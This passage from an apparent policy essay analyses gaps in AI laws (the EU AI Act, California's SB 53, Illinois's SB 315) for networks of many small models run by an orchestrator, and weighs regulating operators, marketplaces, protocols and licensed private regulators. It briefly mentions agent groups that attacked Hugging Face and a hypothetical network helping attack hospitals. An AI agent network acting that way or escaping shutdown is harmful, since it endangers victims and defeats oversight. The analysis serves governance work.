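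Each model in the network took 1% of the computation needed for the state laws to apply. The laws would not apply even if the models' computation were added together, because the total is only 40% of the threshold.

The law doesn't combine revenue across the network either. If the eight developers each earn $100 million a year, their combined revenue is $800 million, but none is a large developer. California counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, which are companies under common control. Supplying the same orchestrator doesn't make developers affiliates.

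SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as harm from an incident that involves a frontier model. If 40 smaller models together caused $2 billion of damage, the incident would fall outside that definition. The law is better suited to a company running many copies of its own frontier model. A large developer has to assess the catastrophic risks of using such models internally, and that assessment could cover groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

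Anyone applying Illinois's SB 315 should check whether its threshold applies to one model or several, whose revenue counts, and whether someone who only connects models has any duties. If a single model must exceed 10²⁶ operations, the network is outside that law too.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department could recommend covering combinations of models, but the legislature would have to make the change.

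### What nobody has to do

As long as nobody offers the network for a high-risk use, neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws in California and New York require anyone to:

- test the 40 models together for dangerous abilities
- test again when a 41st model joins or the company improves its orchestrator
- report an accident that resulted from the combination
- keep a way to stop the whole network.

Other laws still apply. Breaking into a computer is a crime whether it involves one model or 40, data protection law covers client records, and victims can sue. But these laws mostly take effect after harm has occurred, while the rules on systemic risk are meant to identify dangers before they cause harm.

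A real network would probably also include a frontier model, which would close some of the gap because that model's developer would have to assess its risks, including its use in agents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign within its own company: oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. But the developer may not know which 40 specialists its customers have connected to its model, and nobody has to assign the same responsibilities across the eight developers and the orchestrator company.

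The gap is widest in an open network, where agents find one another without an orchestrator. Each firm provides or deploys its own agent, and no firm sells the combined network under its own name. The rules for systems may then apply to each agent separately without making anyone responsible for the network as a whole.

### Changing what the law regulates

The Commission can do only a little about this on its own. It can change the computing threshold and add benchmarks. If it lowered the threshold to 5 × 10²³ operations, all the general-purpose specialists would exceed it, but so would many ordinary models. Each developer would still test only its own models. The Commission can also add high-risk uses, but only within the areas that the Act already lists. A rule for combinations of models would need new legislation, and lawmakers would have to decide who or what it should regulate.

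Laws could regulate developers as organisations. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier AI rules to companies with very large research budgets, whatever models they train. This would cover everything such a company builds and runs, including large groups of its own agents, and the costs would fall on a few rich firms. The proposal wouldn't help in the example, because the eight developers and the orchestrator company are all too small. A large company could also try to avoid the rules by buying specialists from independent suppliers instead of training them itself.

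Regulating the orchestrator's operator would suit the example better, because the small company chooses the 40 models, sees how tasks move between them and can disconnect any one. The EU's draft guidelines already lean toward this approach for high-risk uses, and Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any orchestrator from gaining too much power. But the burden could be heavy. A thorough comparison in one domain cost about $9,900 in the earlier bank example, so 20 domains would cost about $200,000. A regulator could limit this duty to orchestrators whose agents can run code on outside computers, spend money or open private records.

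The company could avoid such a rule by releasing its orchestrator as free software. Each customer would then operate its own network, and many would lack the skill or money to test it. The company could also divide the 40 models between two companies whose orchestrators call each other. The draft principle on linked components could cover that arrangement if lawmakers extended it beyond high-risk uses.

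Regulating how AI is used avoids having to count models, because a bank that unfairly rejects loan applicants does the same harm whether it uses one model or 40. The EU regulates high-risk systems this way, which puts most of the burden on firms in sensitive fields. However, the classification depends on the use the provider intends, so a provider can try to avoid it by leaving loans out of its marketing and instructions. Criminals also won't disclose that they plan to attack a hospital, and a network's ability to help them may be unrelated to its advertised use.

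In an open network, a marketplace may be the only body that deals with all the agents' owners. It could refuse entry to unidentified agents, keep common records and suspend dangerous groups. Tomašev and colleagues favour such controls, despite the risk that somebody captures them. Compliance costs would also give large marketplaces an advantage, and agents could avoid the rules by trading directly with each other.

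Unlike a marketplace, the organisation that maintains a protocol usually can't exclude an agent. It publishes a specification that anyone can use, and it may never see the messages agents send. If it added a safety requirement that users disliked, they could keep using the old version. Lawmakers could reasonably ask it to include fields for identity and delegated authority in the specification, but not to police the traffic.

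The last possibility is to regulate the combined capability directly, which comes closest to addressing what Tomašev and colleagues worry about. The simplest method would be to add up the training computation of every connected model, but this would work badly. If an open protocol connected 1,000 models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, every orchestrator that could reach them would have a total of 10²⁷, even if it only booked holidays. Forty copies of one model would be just as hard to count, because copying a model adds no training.

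A law could instead rely on tests of what the network can do, but the network's members might not know what the law requires of them. Suppose the 41st model gives the network a dangerous ability overnight. The developers of the first 40 haven't changed anything, yet they might have new duties. It would be fairer for a regulator to designate the network, notify a named operator or marketplace, and start the duties from that date. The owners could still split the network and reconnect the parts later, so the designation should still apply to the group even if its name or membership changes.

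For a network like the one in the example, it is probably best to make the orchestrator's operator responsible, with duties that depend on what its agents can do and are permitted to do. In an open network, the marketplace would need to have the same duties.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments may struggle to hire enough people to test networks that change every week. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using regulatory markets, an idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. The government sets the safety goals and licenses private regulators, such as auditors and insurers, to check whether firms meet them. Firms must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Competition gives the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests, and the government can withdraw a licence from one that does poor work.

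In a network, this could reproduce the original problem. If the eight developers hire eight regulators, each may examine only its own client's five models and pass them all. At least one regulator needs access to the whole network, and the orchestrator's operator is the obvious party to hire it. The developers would also have to let that regulator test their models together, which they may resist if they are competitors.

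Firms also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. The government can prevent this only if it can tell which regulators are lax, and that is hard when accidents are rare. Suppose a regulator has 40 clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. Together, they will have about one every 25 years. If a lax regulator's clients are five times as likely to have accidents, they will still have only about one every five years. The government would have to check some of the regulators' work itself, for example by giving them networks with known faults and seeing whether they find the faults.

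Tomašev and colleagues also want disclosure duties to depend on a firm's size, to avoid overburdening small innovators. But in a network of small firms, a company with ten employees may run an orchestrator for thousands of businesses, so the number and power of the agents it directs would be a better measure than its staff or revenue.

### Networks that cross borders

Suppose the orchestrator company is in France, six of the eight developers are in the United States and the other two are in Singapore. The EU's rules apply to any model supplied to the EU market, wherever its developer is. A developer of a general-purpose model outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

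Under the Commission's guidelines, the French company could become the provider of general-purpose models it didn't train. This happens if it gets the models outside the EU from developers that have clearly excluded their use in the EU, and builds them into a service for European customers. It might then need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content for up to 40 models. A small company probably couldn't produce these, so it has a strong reason to choose suppliers that accept EU law.

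The rules are less clear if the orchestrator asks an independent agent in Singapore for help with a single task instead of building the models into its service. That agent may ask another, which may use a model whose developer has never offered it in Europe. If nobody integrated the model into a European system, it is hard to see who would count as its provider under the guidelines. The AI Act also covers some foreign providers and deployers when people in the EU use their systems' output, but a regulator would still have to find them.

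Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements, so that dangerous agents have no safe haven and every agent market meets basic standards. They leave open whether these markets should operate freely across borders or stay within national economies. Keeping them national would make halts easier to enforce but cut users off from specialist agents abroad. A common standard would let markets trade with one another, if each country could check whether the others were enforcing it.

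Even without a treaty, a large market can refuse access to networks that don't meet its standards. This works for companies that want customers there, but it doesn't stop a network that sells no services there from attacking hospitals there from abroad. To stop the attack, the victim's government needs help from the countries where the agents run. If ten of the 40 models run in a country that won't cooperate, the other countries can disconnect the remaining 30, but the ten still running may be the ones the attack depends on.
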